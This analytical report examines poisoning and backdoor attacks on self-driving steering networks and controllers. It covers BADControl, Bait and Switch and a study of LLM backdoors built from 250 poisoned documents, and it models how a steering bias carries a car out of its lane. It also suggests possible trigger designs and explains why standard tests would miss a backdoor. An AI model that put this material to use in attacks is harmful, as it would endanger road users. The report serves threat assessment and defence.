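An insider, or an intruder using an insider's account, has the most options. Gupta and Passerone list phishing, malware, misuse of privileges and dishonest employees or contractors among the ways people steal vehicle data. If the account also has write access, the same methods would let someone alter the data. In a dataset organised like sullyfchen's, they could do this by editing a few lines of text. The main obstacles are safeguards such as access logs, backups and the original copy in the logger.

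The Uber arrangements show why a compromised supplier or recorder is also plausible. In *BADControl*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues write that an attacker could hack the data loggers in a manufacturer's test cars or corrupt an outside supplier or shared repository. They assume the attacker already has this access, so their results don't show how hard it is to get.

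Burbano and colleagues attack a car's low-level controller, which has no camera network. In lane keeping, such a controller turns the car's distance from the lane centre into a steering command, using a few numbers that engineers tune on recorded driving. Poisoning the tuning data planted a backdoor, so that patches on the road could push 62% of the car's body into the opposing lane, compared with 0% without the backdoor. A network like the later PilotNet hands its path to a separate controller, so an attacker could poison that controller's tuning data without changing the camera recordings.

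Developers who use public material also depend on whoever publishes or hosts it. Very large datasets are often split into pieces, called shards, and stored on different servers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that an attacker who gains control of one shard can insert poisoned data at any time. Its examples concern web data and large language models. A steering dataset that a developer downloaded once is less exposed, because later changes on the server don't affect the stored copy.

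Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks*, consider an attacker who adds correctly labeled samples to a public dataset without knowing the victim's network, loss function or training settings. The team altered 3D point clouds (sets of measured points that describe an object's shape), then used a generative network to produce more training samples from them. The poison carried over into the generated samples and disturbed the classifier trained on them, although some earlier work had suggested that this kind of augmentation cleans a dataset by reproducing its most common features.

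This is a warning for developers who build simulated scenes from public recordings, but the experiment was quite different from steering a vehicle. It sorted objects into two classes, used 3,000 training files and allowed the attacker to poison up to 40% of the data.

Pretrained weights can contain a backdoor even if a developer's own recordings are clean. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) studies networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The attacker finds the parts of the network that later training changes least and puts the backdoor there. It remains largely intact after the user trains the network further on clean data. The experiments used robot arms, but a driving developer who starts from someone else's weights takes a similar risk.

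### Bait and Switch

An attacker can poison a driving dataset without editing any of its files. In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) placed electronic billboards beside traffic lights in CARLA, a driving simulator. The network they attacked classifies traffic lights as red, yellow or green and does not steer the vehicle.

The developer had trained the network to recognise traffic lights in one simulated town, A, and was retraining it in another, B, because its accuracy fell from 99.57% in town A to 65.51% in town B. The attacker knew where the car would record and displayed a dog there when the light was green, a cat when it was red and a fish when it was yellow. Human labellers recorded the colour of each light correctly, which makes this a clean-label attack.

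Once the retrained network was in use, the attacker switched the billboard pictures to show a cat at green, a fish at red and a dog at yellow. If the network had learned to identify the colour from the billboards, it would now get the colour wrong.

Town B had 37 traffic lights, and the researchers varied how many had a billboard during retraining. They tested the network at those lights, then at all the lights in town, then at all of them again with the billboards moved a few metres.

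| Lights with billboards in training | Accuracy at those lights | Accuracy at all lights | Accuracy at all lights, billboards moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (8%) | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 (14%) | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| 9 (24%) | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| 18 (49%) | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| 37 (100%) | 33.89% | – | 35% |

With three baited lights, the attack lowered the network's score by about 21 percentage points at those lights and 13 across the town. These losses come from what the network learned in training, not from the billboards themselves, because a network retrained without the bait scored 98.25% on test images that included billboards.

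The choice of billboard images made little difference. With different images and 18 baited lights, accuracy fell from 99.28% to 64%. Retraining only part of the network gave some protection. With 18 baited lights, accuracy at those lights was 73.7% when the developer retrained 21% of the weights, 65.7% with 42%, and 62.4% with all of them.

Even with every light baited, the network still got some information from the lights. After the switch, every billboard picture pointed to a wrong colour, so a network that used only the pictures would have scored 0%, but this one scored 34%.

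Patel and colleagues show that an attacker with no digital access and no knowledge of the network can do serious damage, but their test conditions favoured the attacker. The attacker needed displays synchronised with the signals, at the time and place of retraining. Three lights were 8% of the town's total, and a developer who retrained on recordings from a hundred towns would have a far smaller share of baited images. Patel and colleagues also scored each image separately, whereas a car that compares successive images or checks a map might correct some of the errors.

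For steering, the trigger would have to be something that appears when drivers turn the wheel, such as a distinctive sign before left-hand bends. The attacker could later put the sign on a straight road to try to make the car steer left. But real bends already have other cues, including the lane markings, so the network might learn little from the sign.

A person at the roadside can influence the labels in steering data, unlike those in traffic-light data, because each label is the driver's own action. If an obstacle makes drivers swerve, the data pairs images of the obstacle with a correct record of the swerve. Swerving is usually the right response for the model to learn, but an attacker could place an unrelated object beside the obstacle and later use that object alone to try to make a vehicle swerve.

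### The argument that the threat is realistic

The case for taking these attacks seriously depends on five claims:

1. People outside the developer's control can alter some of its training data.
2. Enough altered recordings get through selection and checks.
3. One attacker can supply enough of them to change the steering.
4. The resulting network passes the developer's tests.
5. Someone would choose this over an easier way to cause a crash.

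Of the assumptions behind these attacks, the best supported is that an attacker can influence the training data. Developers use recordings from other companies' fleets, and anyone can put an object beside a public road, where passing cars may record it. Access to one car is much easier to get than access to a central data store, but it lets an attacker alter less data.

Selection can greatly reduce the number of altered clips that reach training. Suppose a company keeps one clip in a thousand at random. An attacker who gets 250 altered clips into the upload should expect an average of 0.25 to reach training, and would need 250,000 uploads to get 250 through. If the company's selection rules favour rare events, most clips of a staged event that matches those rules might be kept, although staff may also examine unusual clips more closely. The attacker would have to know or guess the rules,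 which again gives insiders an advantage. Checks on incoming data can remove further clips.

Dilution is the usual objection for large fleets: a few hundred bad frames should disappear among millions of good ones. For some attacks this is right. A network trained on squared error tends towards the average label of frames that look alike. If the attacker adds an error Δ to k labels in a group of n similar frames, the average moves by

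shift = (k / n) Δ

If 300 of 30,000 similar frames have labels that are each off by 30°, the shift is 0.3°. With 3 million similar frames, the same 300 wrong labels cause a shift of 0.003°, which is negligible.

A trigger changes the group over which the network averages. Suppose the trigger appears in the k altered frames and also, by chance, in m clean ones. If the network can recognise it, the shift on frames with the trigger is

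shift = k Δ / (k + m)

For a pattern that occurs nowhere else, m is 0 and the shift is the full 30°, however many ordinary frames the fleet collects. For a traffic cone, m grows with the fleet, so dilution again reduces the shift. The formula assumes that the network has learned to separate frames with the trigger from the rest. Whether 300 examples are enough for that has to be tested.

A backdoor also makes it easier to pass the developer's tests, because ordinary test drives don't contain the trigger.

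The weakest claim about training-data attacks is that anyone would choose to carry them out. A person who wants one car to crash can tamper with its brakes or throw something onto the road. An attacker can also target the finished network without access to training. Gupta and Passerone describe a patch that looks like dirt on the road and makes a lane-centring system steer left. Someone who can already write to a developer's servers may also have more direct targets than the training set.

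Unlike these methods, poisoning can affect every car that runs the same network, cause a crash long after the crime, and make the failure look like an ordinary software fault. An attacker would choose it mainly for these advantages, which suggests a state, an extortionist or a resentful employee rather than a vandal.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues had found no real-world incidents by 2024. They rated published attacks on a four-level scale, from a flaw in an algorithm for an unrelated task (level I) to a reported vulnerability in a car on the road (level IV). Five of the six lines of poisoning work in their table reached level II, which covers attacks tested on a relevant task but without a vehicle. The sixth, on lane detection, reached level III with a small test vehicle.

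An investigation after a crash might not uncover poisoning. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that investigators often need the manufacturer's help to interpret a car's recorded data, and that the designs are proprietary. The car's records could show which way it steered, but not the false labels, which would be in the developer's dataset.

On this evidence, an insider or a compromised supplier could realistically plant a backdoor, especially if the developer has a small dataset or little control over its data sources. A roadside attacker trying to change a global fleet is much less likely to succeed.

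### Would 250 poisoned clips be enough?

The strongest evidence against the dilution objection comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each contained the start of an ordinary document, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

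The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

In two other settings, the team again found that a backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen and hardly at all on their share of the data. In the first, the backdoor switched a model's output from English to German, and poisoned samples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. In the second, the backdoor was added during fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows the main run, and made a model comply with harmful requests.

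This agrees with the formula for rare triggers. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of it gives the model no examples that contradict the poison. Souly and colleagues also found that packing many poisoned samples into one batch made them less effective. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned data to learn the attack, but leave this to further research.

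The same logic should apply to a steering network with a distinctive visual trigger, but the number 250 should not be carried over. At 20 frames per second, 250 frames make up only 12.5 seconds of video. Frames from one clip are nearly identical, so a network may learn far less from them than from 250 separate documents. A steering attack must also be more precise than one that produces gibberish, because the output must stay in a harmful range long enough to move the car. However, a steering network usually passes over its dataset many times, so each poisoned frame produces many updates.

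When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the German backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. A company that keeps updating one network with new, clean recordings might weaken a backdoor in the same way. If it retrains from its whole archive each time, it trains on the poisoned clips again in every run.

Research on robots is closer to driving. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes a backdoor in a network that turns camera views and instructions into robot movements. The attackers replaced five of 500 demonstrations. Each replacement was a complete recording of a successful run in a simulator, with images that matched the robot's actions, so a check on image and action timing would not have caught it. Five demonstrations contain many more than five training examples, so the size of the attack depends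 on which is counted. Because five is also 1% of 500, the result can't show whether the number or the share of replaced demonstrations mattered.

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) gives a reason for caution about visual triggers, because it shows that some need more poisoned samples than others. In a model that answers questions about images, some image triggers worked poorly when 1% of the samples were poisoned. All of them worked reliably at about 5%, but the model's performance on clean inputs became less stable. Raising the share also raised the number of poisoned samples, so this doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues.

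Researchers could directly test whether more clean data weakens a backdoor in a steering model by keeping the number of poisoned clips fixed while making the clean dataset twenty times larger. Until someone does, developers can't assume that clean data from a large fleet will dilute a backdoor, and nobody knows how many poisoned clips an attacker would need.

### Who must answer for the data

Vehicle law mostly holds the manufacturer responsible, even when the recordings come from someone else. UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model. The manufacturer must run a cybersecurity management system that covers development, production and the years after sale, and must show how it handles risks from suppliers and service providers. The regulation's list of threats includes back-end servers, update procedures and vehicle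 data, but does not list training data separately. A manufacturer that recognises the risk of poisoned recordings can treat it as a back-end or supplier risk.

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates. A retrained steering network reaches customers' cars as an update, so the manufacturer must protect its delivery and record which version each car has. These duties help against someone who swaps the network on its way to the car, but they do little against poisoning, because the manufacturer would be securely delivering a correctly signed network that it had trained on bad data. EU countries apply both regulations, but the United States does not.

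Two industry documents add some detail, though neither is law in itself. ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles and calls for customers and suppliers to agree in writing who is responsible for what. A developer that buys recordings could use such an agreement to settle who protects the loggers and who reports a breach. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including specifying, checking and maintaining datasets throughout their life. Fernández Llorca and colleagues caution that existing vehicle cybersecurity standards don't necessarily apply to AI components.

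UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision, and relies on Regulation No. 155 for protection against cyberattacks. In the EU, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 adds rules for fully automated vehicles. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that manufacturers must collect data from cars in service and report safety risks, which could reveal a backdoor after it has caused trouble. Market surveillance also lets authorities retest cars already on sale, but a retest would expose a backdoor only if it happened to include the trigger.

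The EU AI Act has the most explicit rules on data. It regulates how developers of high-risk systems collect and prepare training data, and requires them to address attacks that include data poisoning. However, the act as adopted in 2024 largely does not apply to cars directly. It leaves them to vehicle law and requires the European Commission to take these requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules for AI systems that count as safety components.

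It isn't obvious whether a steering network counts as a "safety component", because EU laws define the term differently. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, writing about the draft AI Act, point out that EU machinery law reserves the term for parts that a product can function without, such as an emergency stop. An autonomous car can't function without steering. The AI Act's definition is wider and plainly covers a steering network, since it includes any component whose failure endangers health and safety. Even so, the act's data requirements bind a car maker only once the Commission has written them into vehicle rules.

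## How a wrong steering angle becomes an accident

A poisoned steering network does physical harm only when the car leaves its path. Whether a wrong angle causes that depends on how large the error is, how long it lasts, and whether anything corrects it.

### The path of a car that steers slightly wrong

The kinematic bicycle model is simple enough to work by hand. It treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another. *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses these equations:

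ẋ = v cos ψ

ẏ = v sin ψ

ψ̇ = (v / L) tan δ

A dot over a symbol means its change per second. On a straight road, x is the distance travelled along it, y is the car's sideways offset from the lane centre, and ψ is the angle between the car and the road. The speed is v, the wheelbase is L and the road-wheel angle is δ.

Suppose the car starts in the middle of the lane and its front wheels stay at a small wrong angle δ. For small angles in radians, tan δ ≈ δ and sin ψ ≈ ψ. The heading then grows steadily, ψ = vδt/L, and the sideways speed vψ grows with it. Adding up the sideways movement gives

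y = v²δt² / (2L)

which is the path of an object with a constant sideways acceleration of v²δ/L.

The invented car from the comparison of units has a 2.8 m wheelbase. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a steering error of 0.5° (0.0087 radians) gives it a sideways acceleration of 625 × 0.0087 / 2.8, or about 1.95 m/s². A car 1.8 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side, and at this acceleration it covers that distance in 0.93 seconds. A second later, the car's centre is in the middle of the next lane. At 10 m/s (36 km/h) with the same error, the car takes 2.3 seconds to reach the edge of its lane.

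The car covers the same 23 metres in both cases. Since the distance travelled is s = vt, the formula becomes y = s²δ/(2L), which does not depend on speed. Driving faster doesn't change where the car leaves the lane, but it reduces the time to react.

With a 15:1 steering ratio, this error is 7.5° at the steering wheel, a quarter of the 30° error that Costales and colleagues still counted as accurate. It is also the angle a driver would hold through a bend of 320 m radius. A network that steers straight in such a bend therefore leaves the lane just as quickly.

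How long a steering error lasts matters as much as its size. At 20 frames per second, an error lasting one frame moves the car about 2 millimetres sideways and leaves it pointing 0.2° off course, which the steering system can correct over the next few frames.

### Where the calculation stops being reliable

The bicycle model does not include mass or tyre forces. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020) explains that the model assumes each tyre rolls exactly where it points, so its mismatch with a real car grows at high speed. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) puts the limit of the model's validity at a sideways acceleration of 0.5μg, where μ is the road's friction coefficient and g is gravity. That limit came from comparing the steering angles that the bicycle model and a much more detailed vehicle model needed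 to follow the same curves at different speeds.

On a dry road with μ near 1, the limit is about 4.9 m/s², well above the 1.95 m/s² in the example. If μ falls to 0.4, the example is right at the limit, and on snow or ice the car would probably slide instead of following the calculated arc. Published limits also vary. *Model Validity in Observers* (2025) cites one limit of 0.4g and another of only 0.2g for a more elaborate bicycle model with simple tyres.

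The example also assumes that the wheels jump to the wrong angle instantly. Real wheels take time to turn, so the actual time would be slightly longer than 0.93 seconds.

### What changes when the network keeps correcting

So far the wheels have stayed at the wrong angle whatever the camera showed. A network that has learned to follow a lane reacts to its own mistakes: when the car drifts right, the lane markings shift in the image and the network steers left. Suppose it corrects by k radians for each metre of offset, on top of a constant bias b:

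δ = b − k y

With k = 0.02 and the same 0.5° bias, the correction cancels the bias at y = b/k = 0.0087/0.02 ≈ 0.44 m, so the car would drive permanently off-centre but inside its lane.

However, a correction for offset alone doesn't bring the car to rest there. When the car reaches 0.44 m it is still pointing outwards, so it carries on to 0.87 m, about 2 cm past the edge of the lane, before swinging back. In the model it repeats this swing every three seconds forever. The network must also steer against a wrong heading:

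δ = b − k y − c ψ

With c = 0.5, or half a degree of steering for each degree of heading error, the car drifts out to 0.44 m without overshooting and covers 90% of that distance in two seconds. This fits what NVIDIA saw with its early test robot, which wandered off its path until the team added rotated training images.

The table compares four constant errors for the same car, without any correction and with both corrections.

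| Error at the road wheels | At the steering wheel | Uncorrected, 25 m/s | Uncorrected, 10 m/s | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 1.5° | leaves lane in 2.1 s | 5.2 s | settles 0.09 m off-centre |
| 0.5° | 7.5° | 0.93 s | 2.3 s | 0.44 m |
| 1° | 15° | 0.66 s | 1.7 s | 0.87 m, just over the line |
| 2° | 30° | outside the model's limits | 1.2 s | 1.75 m, well over the line |

The value of k is invented. A network that corrects half as strongly would settle twice as far out. The equations also leave out the delay between the camera and the wheels, which would make the swings harder to damp.

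### Why a backdoor is worse than a bias

If false labels shift every steering angle by the same small amount, the network can still learn how steering depends on the road. It learns the bias b and keeps the two correcting terms, so the car still follows the lane but sits off-centre. This makes the car less safe because it halves the room on one side.

A backdoor can remove the correction entirely. If the trigger makes the network output a fixed angle, y and ψ no longer affect the steering, and the car follows the uncorrected path while the trigger is in view. At 25 m/s, a 0.5° error that the network would otherwise correct takes the car out of its lane in under a second.

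Some backdoors might only add an angle to the network's usual output, so the network would still correct the car's course. The added angle would then have to exceed about 1° at the road wheels, or 15° at the steering wheel, to push this car over the line. Costales and colleagues aimed for 0.8 radians (46°), which would be large enough whether measured at the road wheels or the steering wheel. Their open-loop test couldn't show whether the trigger replaced the network's output or added to it.

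To test whether the trigger stops the network from correcting the car's course, a tester could show it images from a car that is off-centre or pointing the wrong way, with the trigger in view. If the steering angle barely changes between the images, the trigger has stopped the correction.

### Why scores on recorded images predict driving poorly

The same problem affects ordinary testing. Suppose two networks both steer 0.5° too far to the right on a straight road, but only one corrects for drift. Both get the same mean squared error on the test images, because a human driver recorded those images near the lane centre, where y and ψ are close to zero. When the networks drive, the one that corrects for drift stays in its lane, while the other leaves it within 23 metres.

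In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how well open-loop error predicts driving performance. They trained 45 steering networks that differed in training data, architecture and loss function, and tested them at several points in training. Each network then attempted 25 trips in the CARLA simulator while an expert program controlled speed and braking.

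The correlation between mean squared error and the share of completed trips had an absolute value of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Two of the networks had the same error of 0.0066 in a town they hadn't seen in training, but one completed 4% of its trips there and the other 56%. In a closer comparison of two networks with similar errors, one completed most trips, while the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

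Improving the test images raised the correlation more than improving the formula. Adding side-camera views raised it to 0.77, because these images show whether a network steers back towards the lane. With front-camera images alone, the best alternative formula reached 0.65, based only on whether the network steered left, right or straight when it should.

Codevilla and colleagues also expected errors that add up over time to be the most dangerous, since a lasting bias in one direction "inevitably leads to a crash". But adding up errors over successive frames didn't improve the correlation. A likely reason is that the network may correct a bias seen on recorded images once the car moves. The team also dropped the half of the networks with the worst open-loop scores before calculating the correlations, which tends to make correlations look weaker.

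In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) found the same problem in harder driving. They tested 82 variants of one driving model on 36 simulated routes and compared open-loop errors with a driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other violations. The two formulas that Codevilla and colleagues had recommended had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with this score. A new measure, which gives more weight to frames where the network's output is more uncertain, reached 0.69. It might still miss a backdoor, because the test recordings may not contain the trigger and a backdoored network's output may have low uncertainty.

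Networks that output a path have the same weakness. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven such systems and found little correlation between the closed-loop driving score and the distance from the predicted path to the recorded one. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, although the values it lists give about −0.14. With only seven systems, neither differs reliably from zero.

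A score that checks the predicted path for collisions, road edges and progress did much better, at 0.90 across eight systems. Aich and colleagues found a score of this kind less reliable in their tests, so it isn't clear how well the 0.90 result generalizes. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other traffic reacts.

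None of these studies tested poisoned networks. They are still a reason to doubt any claim that the car would crash, or that it would be safe, if the attack was tested only by measuring steering angles on recorded images.

### DeepBillboard's off-track distance

One way to make an angle easier to interpret is to convert it into a sideways distance. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBillboard*, did this for an evasion attack. They painted patterns on a roadside billboard to mislead networks that had been trained on clean data. Their off-track distance is

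d = v · i · sin(α′ − α)

where v is the speed, i is the time between steering decisions, α is the correct steering angle and α′ is the wrong one. To move a car one metre sideways in 0.2 seconds at 40 mph, the error has to be 16.24°. They proposed counting the share of frames above such a threshold, along with the average error over the whole drive past the billboard.

The formula assumes that the car instantly travels in the direction of its steering angle. According to the bicycle model, this assumption exaggerates the effect of one steering decision. If 16.24° is a steering-wheel angle and the steering ratio is 15:1, the car moves sideways about 4 cm in 0.2 seconds and takes nearly a second to move one metre. If the angle is a road-wheel angle, the car would need a sideways acceleration of more than 3g, which ordinary tyres can't provide.

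Measuring the error over the whole drive is still better than testing single images, because the error has to last. The billboards, pasted digitally into recorded scenes, shifted the steering angle of one version of NVIDIA's network by more than 10° on average in six of seven scenes. For another version, which cropped its training images to the road surface and used dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the shift ranged from 0.44° in one scene to 25° in another.

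In the physical tests, Zhou and colleagues put up a printed billboard and drove past it at 20 mph, starting about 100 feet away. At that speed the approach takes about 3.4 seconds, long enough for a lasting error to move a car out of its lane. The average steering error reached 26.44°. But the team had no self-driving car, so a person drove and the network processed the video afterwards, which means its errors never affected the car's path. To anticipate what a misled car would see, the team also recorded drives that deliberately veered off course and used them to design the pattern. Those recordings cover only some of the views such a car would have.

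### Limits on how the wheels can move

Software between the network and the wheels can limit the steering angle, how fast it changes, or the sideways acceleration it causes. An acceleration limit works well against crude attacks. For the example car at 25 m/s, a limit of 3 m/s² would block any road-wheel angle above 0.77°.

The limiter would let the 0.5° error through, and a much tighter limit would stop the car from taking ordinary bends at that speed. A limiter that checks only the command has no information about whether the road bends, so it would have to compare the command with a map or an independent view of the lane.

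Limiting how fast the car can steer slightly delays its departure from the lane. If the wheels can turn by only 0.5° per second, the error takes a full second to build up, and the car leaves its lane after 1.4 seconds instead of 0.93. The limit would also slow an emergency manoeuvre.

### A second opinion on where the lane is

In *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues tested how well two kinds of driving software resist bad steering commands. One was a modular system that planned a route from map data and used a feedback controller to follow it. The other was an end-to-end network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). Both drove at 16 m/s on a simulated motorway and had to overtake six slower cars.

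The attacker waited until another car was alongside, then added a limited amount to the steering changes the software requested. The software could still detect the road, steer against the disturbance and brake. Attacks mostly succeeded once the average disturbance reached about 0.6 on the modular system and 0.5 on the end-to-end network, on a scale where 1 is the mechanical limit. The modular system also stayed closer to its planned path when disturbances were small. Wu and colleagues credit its feedback controller, which constantly measures the car's distance from the path. They suspect the end-to-end network was less precise because its rewards encouraged speed as well as precision.

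The experiment supports the calculation that includes feedback, but it doesn't show that modular systems resist poisoning better. Nobody had poisoned either system. The end-to-end network hadn't learned by behaviour cloning, and the modular system followed correct map data. When a network supplies the path instead, as in later versions of PilotNet, poisoning can make the path wrong, and a good controller will still follow it accurately.

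A separate lane detector or a map could raise an alarm when the network's steering doesn't match the road, but this second source has to be independent of the network. If developers trained the lane detector on the same poisoned recordings as the network, the two might fail together.

The system also has to act early. By the time the example car reaches the edge of its lane, it is moving sideways at 1.8 m/s, and straightening the wheels wouldn't stop that. If the system corrects with an equal and opposite steering angle, it must start within 0.66 seconds at 25 m/s, by which point the car is 0.43 m off-centre. At 10 m/s, it has 1.65 seconds.

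### Can the driver take over in time?

In experiments by Wu and colleagues, successful attacks caused a collision in an average of 0.87 seconds when the end-to-end network was driving and 1.14 seconds when the modular system was. Both averages are shorter than the 1.25 seconds they give as the best human reaction time in complex real traffic, so on average the collision came before even a quick driver could have responded.

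Those attackers chose the worst moment and used large disturbances. With the constant 0.5° error, whether the driver can keep the car in its lane depends on speed. At 10 m/s, a driver who reacts after 1.25 seconds still can. At 25 m/s, the car is 1.5 m off-centre after the same 1.25 seconds, and its side is well over the line. Even if the driver then steers back hard enough for a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², the car moves another 0.7 m outwards before it starts to return. Leaving the lane leads to a collision only if something is in the car's path, so a driver who fails to prevent the lane departure may still prevent a crash.

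Smaller errors allow more time but are harder to notice. With an uncorrected error of 0.1° at 25 m/s, the driver has about 1.5 seconds to start steering back. During the first second the car moves less than 20 cm sideways, which the driver could mistake for normal wandering. Reaction time starts when the driver notices the drift, so 1.25 seconds is optimistic here, especially for someone who has come to trust the system.

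### BADControl: poisoning the correction itself

BADControl, the attack by Burbano and colleagues on a controller's tuning data, targets the numbers that keep a biased car in its lane, such as k and c in the calculation above.

The attacks targeted two common controller designs. A PID controller computes its command from the current error, the error added up over time, and how fast the error is changing. An LQR controller uses several measurements at once, such as the car's offset and heading, and balances accuracy against control effort. Both have far fewer adjustable numbers than a neural network, so a clumsy change would be easy to notice.

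The attack makes the controller resonate. Any feedback system responds more strongly to some frequencies than to others. The offset-only correction above is an extreme case, because its three-second oscillations never die out and a push repeated every three seconds would make them grow. BADControl alters the tuning data so that the finished controller amplifies one frequency as much as possible. It limits the size of each change and the share of the data it alters, and it rejects any change that would make the controller unstable in normal use.

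The changes to the training data can be tiny. In one lane-keeping comparison, the attack altered 10% of the values, each by at most 0.1% of the largest value in the dataset, and raised the controller's strongest amplification from 1 to 2.5 times. When each change was limited to 0.04% of the largest value, the attack had to alter half of the data to reach about 3 times.

In the lane-keeping test, the trigger is a row of evenly spaced patches on the road that disturb the car's lane detection. At a constant speed, the car passes them at the frequency that makes the poisoned controller overreact, so the car swings from side to side with growing force. With the PID controller, 62% of the car's width crossed the lane line, compared with 43% with the LQR controller. For a car 2.09 m wide in a 3.6 m lane, 62% puts the car's centre about 2.05 m from the middle of the lane.

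The 0% for clean controllers reflects how the test was set up. Burbano and colleagues found the disturbance that made a car with a clean controller just touch the lane line, then used the same disturbance on the poisoned one. The clean car was therefore already 0.755 m off-centre. The poisoning multiplied that movement by about 2.7, and slightly stronger patches would have pushed the clean car over the line too.

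In the cruise-control test, the victim follows an ordinary car, which follows the attacker. The attacker repeatedly speeds up and slows down, and the ordinary car does the same. The victim's poisoned controller responds too strongly and too late. In one run, the victim's car was still speeding up after the others had begun to brake. It hit the ordinary car at a speed difference of 19 km/h, and the attacker's car drove away undamaged.

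The often-quoted 100% crash rate applies when the attacker accelerates and brakes at 3.5 to 5 m/s². With gentler driving, up to 3 m/s², the attack caused a crash in 33% of runs with the PID controller and 78% with LQR. Clean controllers never crashed. Moderate random errors in the attacker's driving did not change the number of crashes, while larger errors reduced it by about 40%.

The team repeated the cruise-control attack with small robots moving at 1 m/s. The poisoned robot crashed in half the runs when the attacker varied its speed by 0.25 m/s, and in every run at 0.5 m/s or more. The clean robot never crashed. The team didn't repeat the lane-keeping attack with robots, so the evidence for it comes only from simulation.

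Ordinary search was poor at finding the backdoor. Acero, a program that looks for dangerous manoeuvres by other cars, ran for more than 15 hours on each poisoned cruise controller. It found one crash in 30 runs with the PID controller and none in 30 runs with the LQR controller. At each step, Acero chose the action that brought the cars closest to a collision, but this attack must first let the gap between them grow.

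### Defending the controller

Burbano and colleagues tested two defences that act while engineers tune the controller. One is regularisation, which penalises large values. The table shows the strongest amplification of any rhythm, converted from decibels.

| Poisoned controller | Without regularisation | With regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
| Cruise control, LQR | 5.2 times | 5.2 times |
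| Lane keeping, PID | 2.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Lane keeping, LQR | 1.9 times | 1.0 times |

Regularisation did not help the most vulnerable controller. In LQR tuning, the penalty acts on intermediate values, and the later steps can still produce a controller that resonates. The other figures are the best results across a wide range of penalty strengths. For PID, a strong enough penalty drives all three tuned numbers towards zero. The resulting controller resists the attack partly because it hardly steers or brakes, so low amplification alone does not make a controller useful.

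The second defence, robust optimisation, works only for LQR. It looks for a controller whose amplification stays below a chosen limit for every dataset the attacker could have produced by changing each value by up to a stated amount. In the cruise-control test, it removed the resonance and left the controller's response close to a clean controller's. The guarantee fails if the attacker makes larger changes than the engineers allowed for, which someone with write access to the tuning data could do.

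A tuned controller has so few parameters that engineers can also check it directly. They can use a model of the car that they trust to calculate how strongly the controller responds at each frequency, and look for an unexpected peak. There is no comparably simple check for a steering network trained on images, because its response depends on everything the camera might see.

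## Changing the recorded steering angles

When a network is trained on squared error, its output tends towards the average label of similar frames. The dilution argument for large fleets relied on this averaging, which also lets engineers estimate how false steering labels will affect a network.

### Why squared error makes labels a lever

Suppose n training frames look so alike that the network gives them all the same output ŷ. Training looks for the ŷ with the smallest total squared error, Σ(ŷ − yᵢ)². The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

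2 Σ (ŷ − yᵢ) = 0, so ŷ = (1/n) Σ yᵢ

The best output is therefore the average label. If an attacker adds Δ to a share p = k/n of the labels, the dilution formula becomes

shift = pΔ

The attacker doesn't need to falsify most of the steering angles recorded for similar images, because even a few false angles shift the model's prediction. In principle, a few false labels would not change a classifier's output, because a classifier picks the most common label for similar images.

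A bias of 0.5° at the road wheels took the example car out of its lane in 0.93 seconds at 25 m/s when nothing corrected it. An attacker could produce that bias by shifting 5% of the labels by 10° or 25% of them by 2°. In the 33,608 frames that Chernikova and colleagues used, that would mean altering 1,680 or 8,402 labels.

The 10° changes are much easier to detect than the 2° changes. If unaltered labels for similar frames scatter around the right angle with a standard deviation of 1°, a filter that rejects anything more than 4° from their average would catch practically all the 10° changes but only about 2% of the 2° changes. Checking the steering angle against the car's speed also helps detect the larger change. With a 2.8 m wheelbase, front wheels at 10° put the car on a circle of 16 m radius, which at 25 m/s would require a sideways acceleration of about 4g. Even 2° implies 0.8g at that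 speed, close to the limit of grip on a dry road, so the smaller change would reliably pass this check only at lower speeds, such as 10 m/s, where it implies 0.13g.

False labels also widen the spread of the data. They add p(1 − p)Δ² to the variance of the labels, and for a fixed bias b = pΔ this equals

added variance = b² (1 − p) / p

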